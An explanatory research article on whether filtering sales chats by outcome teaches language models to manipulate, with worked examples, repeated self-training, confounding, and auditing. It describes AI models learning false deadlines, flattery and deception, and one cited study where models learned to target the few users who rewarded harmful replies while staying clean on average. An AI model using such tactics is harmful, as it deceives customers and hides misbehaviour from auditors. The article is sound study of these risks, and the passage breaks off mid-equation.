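# Does selecting human demonstrations by outcome teach models to manipulate?

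## What does it mean to select human demonstrations by outcome?

Outcome filtering is a way of choosing training data for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A developer gathers demonstrations, which are recorded examples of people doing a task, keeps only those that ended in a chosen result, such as a sale or a five-star rating, and trains the model to reproduce them. The developer doesn't have to define good selling, because the examples are chosen by result. But customers buy for both good and bad reasons, and a sale alone doesn't show whether the seller found the right product or wore the customer down. The concern is that a model trained on successful conversations may learn flattery, pressure and deception along with skill.

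Whether selecting human demonstrations by outcome teaches models to manipulate depends on four things that are easy to confuse: who produced the conversations, how the developer uses the outcome, what counts as manipulation, and which baseline the trained model is compared with.

### From sales chats to a trained seller

Suppose a firm that sells mattresses online has 10,000 chats between its sales staff and customers. It wants a model that can write the staff's side.

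The firm first collects the transcripts, removes names and addresses, and marks who wrote each turn. It then labels the chats by outcome. A customer may buy three days later from another device, or buy the mattress and return it, so the firm has to match its chats to its order records and decide how long to wait. *SalesLoop* (2026), a system that ranks sales leads partly from dialogue transcripts, uses a 30-day window. Many chats may never get a label. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, of which 17.4% had an outcome label.

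Suppose 2,000 of the mattress chats led to a purchase within the window. The firm keeps those and discards the other 8,000. Each kept chat becomes a set of training examples, one for every seller turn. The input is everything the customer and seller have written so far, and the target is only the seller's next message.

The outcome label applies to the whole chat, though, while the model trains on single turns. If a sale followed five patient answers and one invented deadline, all six turns enter the training set and are treated equally. The discarded chats aren't used in training, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid. A firm could instead use process-based filtering, which means reading the transcripts and dropping those in which the seller behaved badly, whatever the customer did afterwards. This takes more work because somebody has to judge the behaviour.

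### Imitation and reinforcement

The firm's last step is imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict what the demonstrator did next in each situation. For language models the usual form is supervised fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on chosen example texts. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is to minimise the average of −log π(y | x) over the demonstrated responses, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to a response y after a conversation x. With enough data and a flexible enough model, that average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so the model learns to imitate whichever sellers remain in the set.

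In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response gets a score R, and training raises the average score by making high-scoring responses more likely. Because there is no target text, the model can learn to write responses that nobody demonstrated. Lambert (2025) adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning adjusts a model word by word towards specific examples, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback works on whole responses and also discourages bad ones.

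A program can score computer code by testing whether it runs, but no firm can test a million draft sales pitches on real customers. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts the outcome from the text, and use its prediction as the score. Lambert calls such a signal a proxy at best, and warns that training can over-optimise it, raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

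Filtering demonstrations by outcome makes imitation learning more like reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats the removal of failures as reward-weighted fine-tuning, in which each record counts in proportion to its frequency times its reward. The mattress firm's method is the case where a chat has a reward of 1 if it ended in a sale and 0 otherwise. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse.

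Let μ be the probability of a given seller's performance among the original staff, π its probability under the model, and R its reward. The model's expected reward is at least the average of R × π/μ over the staff's records. Any positive number z satisfies z ≥ 1 + log z, so this average is at least the average of R × (1 + log(π/μ)). Training can change only the R × log π part of that expression, and the average of that part is the filtered imitation objective. The bound is tight when the model behaves like the original staff, and it loosens as the model moves away from them. A firm that trains a model to copy its best conversations is therefore also optimising it for sales, though only to a limited extent and from a fixed set of records.

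### Three sources of "successful" text

Qin and Springenberg call behaviour cloning on curated or filtered data "the predominant paradigm" for fine-tuning language models. The practice predates today's chatbots. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* explains how Radford, Wu and colleagues chose the training pages for GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They wanted varied text containing natural demonstrations of many tasks, but found much of the open web unintelligible, and checking pages by hand would have cost too much. So they took pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, if the link had earned at least 3 karma, a score based on other users' votes. After cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents remained. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* credits Reddit with "decentralized curation by design". The votes recorded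 users' reactions, and pages did not have to be accurate to be included. Radford and colleagues wrote that readers might have found a link educational or "just funny".

People wrote both the web pages used to train GPT-2 and the mattress chats, and other people's reactions determined which text was kept. Tannenbaum's sales agent also learned from human reactions, in part through pairs of seller turns sorted by whether the customer then moved towards a purchase or left.

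Other developers select from a model's own outputs. In rejection fine-tuning, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, a developer samples perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt from the current model, ranks them with a reward model, and fine-tunes the model on the highest-ranked responses with the ordinary imitation objective. *CUA-Master* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that operates a computer. In each round, its developers add the new runs that passed verification to the old ones, then fine-tune from the same base model again to avoid drift. They then switch to reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the results of execution. A program can verify that an agent completed a task on a computer, but it cannot so easily verify that a mattress seller served a customer well.

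A developer can also train a model directly against a learned score. *SalesLoop* describes a commercial system that produces such a score. A small language model reads the transcript, a second component reads structured data about the lead, and the system outputs one number, which its developers use to rank leads. They trained the first version on 9.2 million historical samples and update it monthly. If the mattress firm used a similar number to reward a model for writing sales chats, training would favour whatever text scored well, including text that exploits the scorer's mistakes.

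These differences limit what one can infer from an experiment. A model fine-tuned once on human chats starts from the tactics that salespeople used. A model that learns from its own best outputs starts from the tactics it already produces, and repeated rounds or a learned score can change its behaviour much more than a single pass over the data would. Evidence that repeated optimisation produced manipulation is therefore only weak evidence about the mattress firm. Nor would it be very reassuring about repeated optimisation if a model showed no manipulation after one pass over human chats.

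### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is the kind of manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. The study treats coercion separately because it restricts a person's options by force.

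In the mattress chats, a seller using rational persuasion might point out that a customer with a sore back asked for a firm bed and that one model is firmer than the rest. A seller using flattery might say, "You've a better eye than most people who write in, so I'll only show you the top range." One using pressure might say, "I know you've said no, but what's stopping you from ordering tonight?" One using deception might say, "This one has a ten-year guarantee," when the guarantee lasts two years.

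Real chats are harder to classify. "The price goes up at midnight" is useful information if true, but if false it is both deceptive and a form of pressure, and nobody can tell which from the transcript without the firm's price list. Flattery is harder still, and it is not among the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues track, which include appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, and false urgency or scarcity. A sincere compliment harms nobody, but a compliment becomes manipulative when it is used in place of a reason. Flattery also overlaps with sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

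The legal boundary is narrower. *Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or ones that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", to change what people do. The ban applies if "the objective, or the effect" is to distort their behaviour substantially by making them noticeably less able to decide on an informed basis. The techniques must also cause significant harm, or be likely to, and must lead a person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, a condition set out in full in Algolia's *Article 5*, a searchable copy of the provisional text. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II* of an independent guide to the Act.

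The words "or the effect" matter most for outcome filtering, because the mattress firm kept the chats that led to sales without intending to manipulate anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even without an intention to manipulate. That reading is slightly hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully", but on that reading a firm cannot defend itself by saying it merely copied its data. The harm condition narrows the ban. Selling an overpriced mattress would probably not meet it, while selling a ruinous loan might. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately cover more than the Act does, because they hold that the process of manipulation wrongs people even when it fails or does them little harm.

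Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model attempts manipulation, which they call propensity, from how well its attempts succeed, which they call efficacy. They tested the two separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. One version of the model had a hidden persuasive goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another had the hidden goal without those instructions and was told not to deceive. A control group read static cards that favoured one side.

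In conversations about public policy, the model told to manipulate used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses, against 8.8% for the other version. Yet the share of participants who became more convinced of a view they already leaned towards was nearly the same, 56% and 55%, compared with 47% for the cards. In the finance studies, however, the instructions to manipulate did strengthen more beliefs. Another language model judged which responses contained cues. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set built from difficult ones, so small differences in how often the models used cues may not be reliable.

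An outcome filter selects successful demonstrations, but the concern here is how often a model tries to manipulate. Training could increase manipulation attempts without increasing sales.

### What "teach" could mean

Suppose the mattress firm's sellers invented a deadline in 10% of all 10,000 chats and in 15% of the 2,000 that ended in a sale. Suppose also that the language model invented one in 1% of test conversations before any fine-tuning. If it copies the 2,000 successful chats faithfully after fine-tuning on them, it will invent a deadline in 15% of test conversations.

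Manipulation is more common in the model's output than in the unselected human data (15% against 10%), and this comparison isolates the effect of the filter. The cleanest way to run it is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on 2,000 chats drawn at random and test both copies.

One can instead compare the model with itself before training. This shows a larger increase, from 1% to 15%, but most of it comes from imitating salespeople at all, because the copy trained on random chats would have reached about 10% without any selection by outcome. The two comparisons can also give opposite results. If invented deadlines put customers off and appeared in only 6% of the successful chats, fine-tuning on those chats would still raise the model's rate from 1% to 6%, even though the filter had made the training data more honest than a random sample.

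On the remaining reading of "teach", the model would manipulate in situations that its training data did not contain. The mattress model might invent deadlines when a customer wants a refund or someone asks about a medical decision. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether persuasion spreads in this way. They fine-tuned a small open model on factual arguments about harmless topics, then gave it messages from simulated users who doubted various claims, without asking it to persuade anyone. On conspiracy theories, the share of first replies that argued for the claim rose from 23% to 59%. Chang and colleagues did not filter the arguments by whether they had changed anyone's mind, and their measure counts any advocacy, honest or not. Their result is therefore evidence about whether persuasion can spread beyond its training topics, but it does not show whether selection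 by outcome would spread manipulation.

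## How does keeping only the successes change what a model copies?

Outcome filtering makes a tactic more common in the training data if chats with it succeed more often than chats in general, and less common if they succeed less often. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the size of the change.

Let P(T) be the share of all chats that contain a tactic T, P(S) the share of all chats that succeed, and P(S | T) the success rate among chats that contain the tactic. The tactic's share of the successful chats is then

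P(T | S) = P(T) × P(S | T) / P(S)

The factor P(S | T) / P(S) is the tactic's lift, which is how many times more common the tactic is among the successes than among all chats. No tactic succeeds more than 100% of the time, so lift cannot exceed 1 / P(S). A filter that keeps a smaller fraction of chats can therefore distort a tactic's share more. If a firm sells in half of its chats, filtering can at most double the share, but if it sells in one chat out of fifty, filtering could in principle multiply the share by fifty.

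In a new hypothetical set of 10,000 mattress chats, sellers used pressure tactics, such as false deadlines or persistence after a clear refusal, in 1,000 chats, and 300 of those (30%) ended in a sale. Of the other 9,000 chats, 1,800 (20%) ended in a sale. The overall sale rate was therefore 21%. The firm keeps only the 2,100 chats that ended in a sale, and pressure appears in 300 of them (14.3%), compared with 10% of all chats. The lift is 30/21, about 1.43, well under the cap of 1/0.21, about 4.76.

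Now suppose that pressure puts customers off, so that only 100 of the 1,000 chats with pressure end in a sale. The firm keeps 1,900 chats, and pressure appears in 5.3% of them. A model that copies these chats will press customers about half as often as the sellers did.

In this formula, a tactic's lift doesn't depend on whether the tactic is honest. Patient advice would get the same lift as pressure if it also sold mattresses 30% of the time. A tactic can also get this lift without having caused the sales, since sellers may press hardest on customers who were about to buy anyway.

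Filtering once often changes the mix of tactics only modestly. In the first example, chats with pressure end in a sale 1.5 times as often as chats without it, yet the share of chats with pressure rises by only 4.3 percentage points, because most sales came from the many chats without it. Even a tactic that always worked would stay rare if it started rare. If it appeared in one chat in 1,000 before filtering, it would appear in about one in 210 afterward.

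### Selecting again from the model's own successes

Suppose the firm now deploys its model, records the model's chats with new customers, keeps those that end in a sale and trains the next version on them. The sellers' side of the training data then comes from the model instead of people, and the firm repeats the selection.

The odds of pressure are the number of chats with pressure divided by the number without it, and they start at 1 to 9. In every round, 30% of the chats with pressure pass the filter, compared with 20% of the others, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.5. In the table, the first round filters the human chats, and each later round filters chats that a model wrote.

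| Rounds of selection | Chats with pressure | Chats ending in a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 21.0% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 28.6% |

Over ten rounds, the sales rate rises by a little more than a third, while pressure becomes almost nine times as common. A firm that tracked only its sales would see a slow, welcome improvement. If pressure led to a sale only 10% of the time, the odds of pressure would halve each round, and its share would fall below 0.4% after five rounds.

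*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. In its set-up, a user sees K outputs from a model, such as four images for one prompt, and picks one, and is more likely to pick outputs with a higher reward. The next model trains only on the picks. One round can multiply an output's share by at most K, which matches the cap on lift, because keeping one output in K is like having a success rate of 1/K.

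They also show that the expected reward (strictly, the expected value of e raised to the reward) grows at each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The guaranteed growth is therefore larger when the outputs differ more in quality. In the long run, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs among those the first model could already produce. When K is very large, t rounds give the same model as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the original model. Each further round therefore has the same effect as weakening that penalty, although the developer never writes down a reward or trains on a failure.

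Ferbach and colleagues find that mixing a fixed share of real data into every round of training keeps the model within a bounded distance of that data, though the reward still rises above its starting level. In the mattress example, if half of each round's training set were the original, unfiltered human chats, the share of chats that use pressure would settle at about 16% instead of climbing towards 100%.

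### Perfect copying and unchanged customers

The table assumes that each model reproduces the exact mix of tactics in its training set, but real models also keep habits from earlier training, and a small training set may miss a rare tactic by chance. Developers also often run models at a sampling "temperature" below 1, which makes the more likely choices even more likely. In a single choice between applying pressure and not applying it, a temperature of 0.8 would reduce a 14.3% chance of pressure to about 9.6%, but raise an 86.5% chance to about 91%. The same setting can therefore slow a tactic's spread while it is in the minority and speed it up once it is in the majority.

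The table's figures also hold only if customers keep responding to pressure the same way. After several false deadlines, they might stop believing them. If the success rate of pressure fell to 20%, its lift would drop to 1 and its share would stop growing. Below 20%, the filter would reduce its share.

Customers could also drift the other way, with their tastes moving towards whatever the model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. If training relies only on outputs that users picked, the process has many possible end points, one for each output. An output takes over completely if it starts with a large enough share and users' tastes are close enough to it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". If the developer mixes in enough fixed reference data each round, the model reaches the same end point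 wherever it starts. Their experiments on image generation and on news text written by GPT-2 agree with the theory. Still, drift towards the familiar seems to describe taste in pictures better than patience with pushy salespeople, so it isn't obvious which way customers' reactions to pressure tactics would move.

### Why one pass is a weak form of reinforcement learning

Repeatedly selecting successes and fine-tuning on them moves a model towards whatever sells best, as reinforcement learning does. A single round moves it only part of the way, and Qin and Springenberg derive a lower bound that explains how far.

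That bound, from the previous section, is the average of R × (1 + log(π/μ)) over the human chats, where π/μ compares a chat's probability under the model with its probability among the sellers. Failed chats have R = 0 and drop out, which leaves the overall success rate times an average over the chats that the filter keeps:

model's sales rate ≥ P(S) × (1 + average over kept chats of log(π/μ))

Fine-tuning on successes raises this floor under the model's sales rate.

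The pressure example shows how quickly the lower bound falls further below the true rate as the model's behavior moves away from the human data. We can calculate both sides of the inequality by treating each chat as only a choice between pressing and not pressing.

| Model's share of chats with pressure | True sales rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as the sellers) | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 14.3% | 21.4% | 21.2% |
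| 50% | 25.0% | 15.2% |
| 90% | 29.0% | −12.0% |

The true sales rate keeps rising as the model pressures a larger share of customers, up to 100%. The bound peaks when that share is 14.3%, the value the lift formula gives, and eventually falls below zero, where it is uninformative because a sales rate can't be negative. It falls because the logarithm heavily penalises a model that makes any recorded success very unlikely, and most of the recorded sales involved no pressure. Reinforcement learning with the same reward would move the model towards pressuring every customer, whereas imitating the successes stops at 14.3%.

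Qin and Springenberg illustrate the gap with two levers, one that pays out half the time and one that always does. The demonstrator pulls them at random, so the better lever appears twice as often as the worse one among the pulls that paid out. A model fine-tuned on those pulls chooses the better lever two thirds of the time and wins five times out of six. It does better than the demonstrator but never learns to avoid the worse lever, because it has not seen the failures.

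### Tightening the bound

The remedy, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, gives each kept example a weight of q/μ, where q is the example's probability under a slightly older copy of the model being trained. As the model becomes more likely to produce some successes than others, those successes count for more in training. In the lever example, the model ends up pulling the better lever every time.

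For a sales model, ordinary fine-tuning on successes aims for shares proportional to μ × the success rate. The extra weight of q/μ cancels the sellers' probabilities, so the target becomes proportional to q × the success rate. A developer would get the same target by collecting the current model's own chats and keeping those that ended in a sale. A full update is therefore equivalent to another round of selection, but it needs no new customers. If nothing limited the updates, repeating them on the mattress chats would produce the same shares as in the table of repeated rounds, using one fixed set of human conversations.

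In practice, Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth the weights, which can become extreme for long texts. This keeps the model closer to the original data. They also note that in the lever example the model collapses onto a single action, "which happens to be correct here", but the action a sales filter favours may not be correct.

They tested the method on reasoning and simulated robot control, not on persuasion. They used it to fine-tune an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 curated examples of mathematical and scientific reasoning. The model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. The score rose from 60.6% to 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and barely changed on the MATH 500 problem set. Gains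 in robot control were also uneven. The score rose from 66.2 to 75.8 on one walking task, but only from 84.9 to 85.0 on a hopping task.

Later comparisons are mixed. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the importance-weighted method trained similarly to the paper's own method but scored lower in the end. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a related method that weights each word by the model's own probability for it, helps in some kinds of reasoning but is unstable on other tasks. These scores don't affect the mathematical point that, even with the same dataset, the further a developer departs from plain copying, the further the model can move towards the tactic that sells best.

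### Learning from people's successes and from its own

How strongly the training affects the model also depends on where the successful chats come from. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that when a model trains on its own successes, each fine-tuning update equals that of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The only difference is a scaling factor equal to the fraction of attempts that succeeded.

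The update changes when the successes come from a source other than the model being trained. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse models that train on answers from a better-informed source, such as the same model with a hint. Without a correction, training acts as if each answer's reward had been multiplied by the source's probability of giving that answer, divided by the model's. In their example, two correct answers each earn a reward of 1. The source gives the first answer 10% of the time and the model gives it 1% of the time, while the second answer's rates are 2% and 4%. The effective rewards are therefore 10 and 0.5, so training reinforces the first answer twenty times as strongly, although both are correct.

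Human sellers are also an outside source. Suppose a model pressed customers in 1% of its chats before fine-tuning, while the sellers pressed them in 10%. The average effective reward is 0.3 × 10%/1% = 3 for a chat with pressure and 0.2 × 90%/99% ≈ 0.18 for one without. If the model learned from its own chats instead, these rewards would be 0.3 and 0.2. The human records therefore push the model towards pressure much more strongly at first, but this effect disappears as the model's rate of pressure approaches 14.3%, where both effective rewards equal 0.21. Selecting from the model's own chats has a weaker effect, but it continues to favour pressure for as long as pressure sells better.

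A single pass over human data can only reweight what people already did. The lift formula multiplies a tactic's existing share, so a tactic with a share of zero stays at zero. If no seller ever posed as a doctor, no recorded sale can make posing as a doctor more likely, even if it would sell many mattresses. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model that posed as a doctor once by chance and made the sale would become more likely to do it again.

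A model may still do something that no seller did, such as combining one seller's flattery with another's false deadline or drawing on text it learned before fine-tuning. But training on the filtered data doesn't directly reward it for doing so.

Repeated selection blurs the line between finding a tactic and inventing one. Take a trick that appears in one chat in 10,000 and always works, while everything else sells 20% of the time. After one round it is still in only about 0.05% of chats, and few people reading a sample of the training data would ever come across it. Its odds grow fivefold with each round, though, and after six rounds it appears in about 61% of chats. (This again assumes perfect copying; a small sample could easily lose the trick in the first round.)

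### Asking for a success instead of filtering for one

A firm that would rather not discard 79% of its chats can instead use outcome-conditioned training. It trains the model on all the chats, with the label "sold" or "not sold" at the start of each, and then puts "sold" at the start of every real conversation.

In theory, labelling chats by outcome instead of filtering them produces the same tactics when the model is given the label "sold", because the chats with that label are the ones the filter would have kept. A model that learned the labelled data perfectly would use pressure in 14.3% of chats when given "sold" and in 8.9% when given "not sold". A model that ignored the label would use pressure in 10% of chats, as the sellers did.

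Outcome-conditioned methods have been compared with behaviour cloning in offline RL, where a model learns from fixed records without new trials. The best-known of these methods is the Decision Transformer, a network of the type behind language models that predicts each action from what came before and the reward still to be earned. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found it substantially better than behaviour cloning on all attempts, good and bad, when rewards were sparse and the data poor.

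Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, added the missing comparison by cloning only the best 10% of attempts. Across nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running, this filtered cloning averaged 78.2 points, the Decision Transformer 75.4 and unfiltered cloning 38.7. Filtered cloning beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine datasets, but the gap between their averages is small relative to the standard deviations of around six points.

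Two robot-arm tasks are closer to a sale, because each attempt either succeeds or fails. On these tasks, filtered cloning reached an 89% success rate, the Decision Transformer 86% and unfiltered cloning 45%. Omori and colleagues say the first two methods performed similarly because, with a yes-or-no outcome, the network learns from the label only which attempts were good. Bayes' rule would suggest much the same explanation.

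Machines generated the attempts in those robot-arm records. For human records, the most useful evidence comes from StarCraft II, a two-player strategy game in which the opponent, like a customer, adds a lot of uncertainty. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents on about 1.4 million games between people. When they conditioned an agent on winning, they noticed no difference in its play, and it "seemed to ignore the return conditioning". They attribute this to the noise that opponents introduce and the method's inability to combine good parts of different games. Sales conversations may have the same problem. If the outcome label does little to help predict what the seller will write next, the model can ignore it and behave like the average seller. A model trained only on the successes can't fall back on copying the average of all sellers, because the failures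 are no longer in the data.

However, filtering leaves a model with less data to learn from. Mathieu and colleagues measured win rates against a strong built-in computer opponent. An agent that cloned all the games won 84% of the time. One that cloned only games by top-rated players won 65%, and one that cloned only those players' wins won 51%, with about 32,000 records to learn from instead of 2.8 million. The best agent in this comparison won 89% after cloning all the games and then fine-tuning on wins by the very best players. The researchers trained only one agent per setting, and this last method selects for skill as well as winning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome. But it resembles the way firms build sales models, which they train broadly first and then on a small set of successes.

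Conditioning, unlike filtering, also lets a firm ask for a larger outcome than any seller achieved, if the outcome is a number such as the value of an order. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with simulated walking robots. One simple network's performance rose with the requested score up to about the best in its data. When they requested higher scores, its performance dropped sharply on the poorest dataset. The Decision Transformer's performance held steady, apparently because it could ignore the requested score. When they rebuilt it so that it had to use that score, its performance dropped in the same way.

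One proposal is to give high-scoring records more weight instead of discarding the others, and to train the model to stay close to recorded behaviour when a request is out of range. If a sales model is asked for a larger order than any in its data, we can no longer be sure that a single pass only reweights what people did, because the lift formula describes chats that took place, and none of them shows what such an order would look like.

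## What if the tactic did not cause the success?

A customer may buy a mattress in spite of something the seller said. Suppose a seller answers a question about back pain well, then annoys the customer by inventing a deadline, and finally wins the sale by apologising and offering a free trial. Outcome filtering labels whole chats, so all three turns count as successes. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in customer-service agents that learn only from the final result, which gives the same credit to a good question, an error and the later repair of that error.

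Luck, easy customers and differences between sellers can all give a useless tactic a high lift, or hide the effect of one that works.

### Luck

Luck distorts the measured success of rare tactics most, because good and bad luck largely even out for common ones. Suppose 20% of all chats end in a sale, and a verbal habit with no effect on customers appears in only 20 chats. On average, four of those chats will end in a sale, but there is about a 9% chance that seven or more will, which would give the habit a lift of at least 1.75. If the data contain a hundred such habits, the filter will promote about nine of them at least this strongly by chance.

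However, more data does not help if the filter removes every failed gamble. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three options, which the demonstrator picks equally often. One option always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The last never gives exactly 1. Among the records with a reward of 1, a third come from the gamble and two thirds from the safe option. A model that clones those records gambles a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, although the safe option would have given 1 every time. Collecting more records and filtering them the same way would not change these proportions.

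Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks that depend on chance in this way. For the mattress firm, a false guarantee could be a gamble that usually helps close the sale but occasionally leads to a refund and a lawsuit. If the firm keeps only profitable chats, the training data will leave out the ones that led to lawsuits.

With a yes-or-no outcome, nothing is worse than a lost sale, but luck still keeps poor tactics in the data. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which a good action nearly always succeeds and a bad one nearly always fails, but the demonstrator rarely picks the good one. If the success rates are 90% and 10%, and the demonstrator picks the good action 10% of the time, each action supplies the same number of successes. A model that learns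 from those successes chooses each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, when always choosing the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

They also prove that a model that conditions on a good result falls short of the best possible behaviour by at most ε × (1/α + 3) × H², where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of records that reached the requested result, and H is the number of steps. When nothing depends on chance, ε is zero and so is the shortfall, provided the request matches the best achievable result. For a ten-step sales chat with ε at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the limit is 80, which guarantees nothing when a chat can earn at most one sale. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive nearly the same result for outcome filtering, in which a model is trained to imitate only the top few per cent of records.

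### Easy customers and strong sellers

Customers also differ before the seller writes anything, and sellers adapt to them. A cheerful customer who has already chosen a mattress gets cheerful replies and then buys it, so it looks like the seller's cheerfulness helped make the sale.

Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, studied 4,861 volunteer counsellors at Crisis Text Line, an American service that supports people in distress by text message. Counsellors used more positive language in conversations that texters later rated as helpful. But a person with a milder problem may both invite a more upbeat tone and be easier to help, so the positive language may not have caused the better ratings.

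To separate the counsellor's style from the texter's situation, researchers measured each counsellor's style on half of that person's conversations and the results on the other half, so a counsellor's reaction to one easy texter could not count as both style and success. They also compared only counsellors who worked the same shifts, because the service assigned texters at random within a shift. After these corrections, they concluded that the link between positive language and good outcomes came largely from circumstances. Longer messages and replies that echoed the texter's words still went with better ratings. A firm whose chat system assigns customers at random could run the same check on its sellers.

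The corrected figures still come from comparing people who differ in more than one habit. Suppose one mattress seller knows the products well, sells in 30% of her chats and compliments the customer in 60% of them. Another sells in 10% and pays compliments in 20%. They handle equally many chats, and the compliments have no effect. Compliments appear in 40% of all their chats but in 50% of the successful ones, because the better seller pays more of them. A model that copies the successes will flatter customers more often, and it may not acquire the product knowledge that led to the extra sales. Counsellors who write longer messages may likewise be more attentive in other ways. Zhang and colleagues studied which counsellors should take more conversations, and warn that training people to adopt a habit raises further difficulties.

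### Hesitant customers and ready ones

So far, these errors have made useless tactics look good, but they can also make an effective pressure tactic look bad, which is harder to notice.

Suppose half of the firm's 10,000 customers are hesitant and half are ready to buy. Sellers pressure 40% of the hesitant customers but only 5% of the ready ones, who seldom need it. Hesitant customers buy 15% of the time under pressure and 10% without it. Ready customers buy 50% of the time either way.

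| Customers | All chats | Share with pressure | Chats ending in a sale | Share of those with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 5,000 | 40% | 600 | 50% |
| Ready | 5,000 | 5% | 2,500 | 5% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 22.5% | 3,100 | 13.7% |

Filtering raises the share of chats with pressure from 40% to 50% among hesitant customers, even though the overall share falls from 22.5% to 13.7%, which makes the firm's data look cleaner. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because the filter discards 88% of the chats with hesitant customers but only half of those with ready ones, so most of the remaining chats are with people whom sellers rarely pressed.

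Hesitant customers often say things like "I'd need to think about it", and a model that recognises them perfectly will pressure half of them. If it serves the same mix of customers as the sellers did, it will use pressure in 27.5% of its chats. That is more than the sellers' 22.5% and twice the share in its training data. A model that could not tell hesitant customers from the rest would pressure everyone 13.7% of the time. Being better at reading customers therefore makes the model pressure more of the people on whom pressure works, but the firm's sales rate rises only from 31% to 31.25%.

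Averages can hide this from an auditor. The auditor would find a 13.7% rate of pressure in a random sample of the training data, and the same rate when testing the model on opening messages from successful chats. Even a test on live customers can mislead, because the average falls when more of them are ready to buy, as during a sale. The auditor has to compare the model's rate of pressure with the sellers' rate separately for each type of customer.

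Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models can learn to treat people this differently. They trained models repeatedly on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded harmful replies, the models learned to recognise those users from context and behaved properly with the rest. Because the training was repeated, the result is weak evidence of how far the mattress model would go, but it shows that a model can treat a small group very differently without changing the average much.

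Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a template for a split audit in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and sent them pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and its opposite. They measured how much the goal increased exploitation of what each customer disclosed, then subtracted the increase for the other customer from the increase for the vulnerable one. In the nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 for anxious ones. It was −3.4 for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so an auditor who grouped all vulnerable customers together would have understated the effect on the first two groups. The models got the goal from instructions, not training, but a firm could send the same pairs to a model before and after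 fine-tuning it on the firm's best chats.

### Comparing each turn with what usually follows

The technical repair is to judge each turn against what usually follows from the same point in a conversation. Let V be the chance of a sale given everything that came before the seller's turn, and let Q be the chance once the seller has taken it. The difference, Q − V, is the turn's advantage. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, a method for training agents over many turns, show how a whole-conversation result R mixes this advantage with other things:

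R − average R = (R − Q) + (Q − V) + (V − average R)

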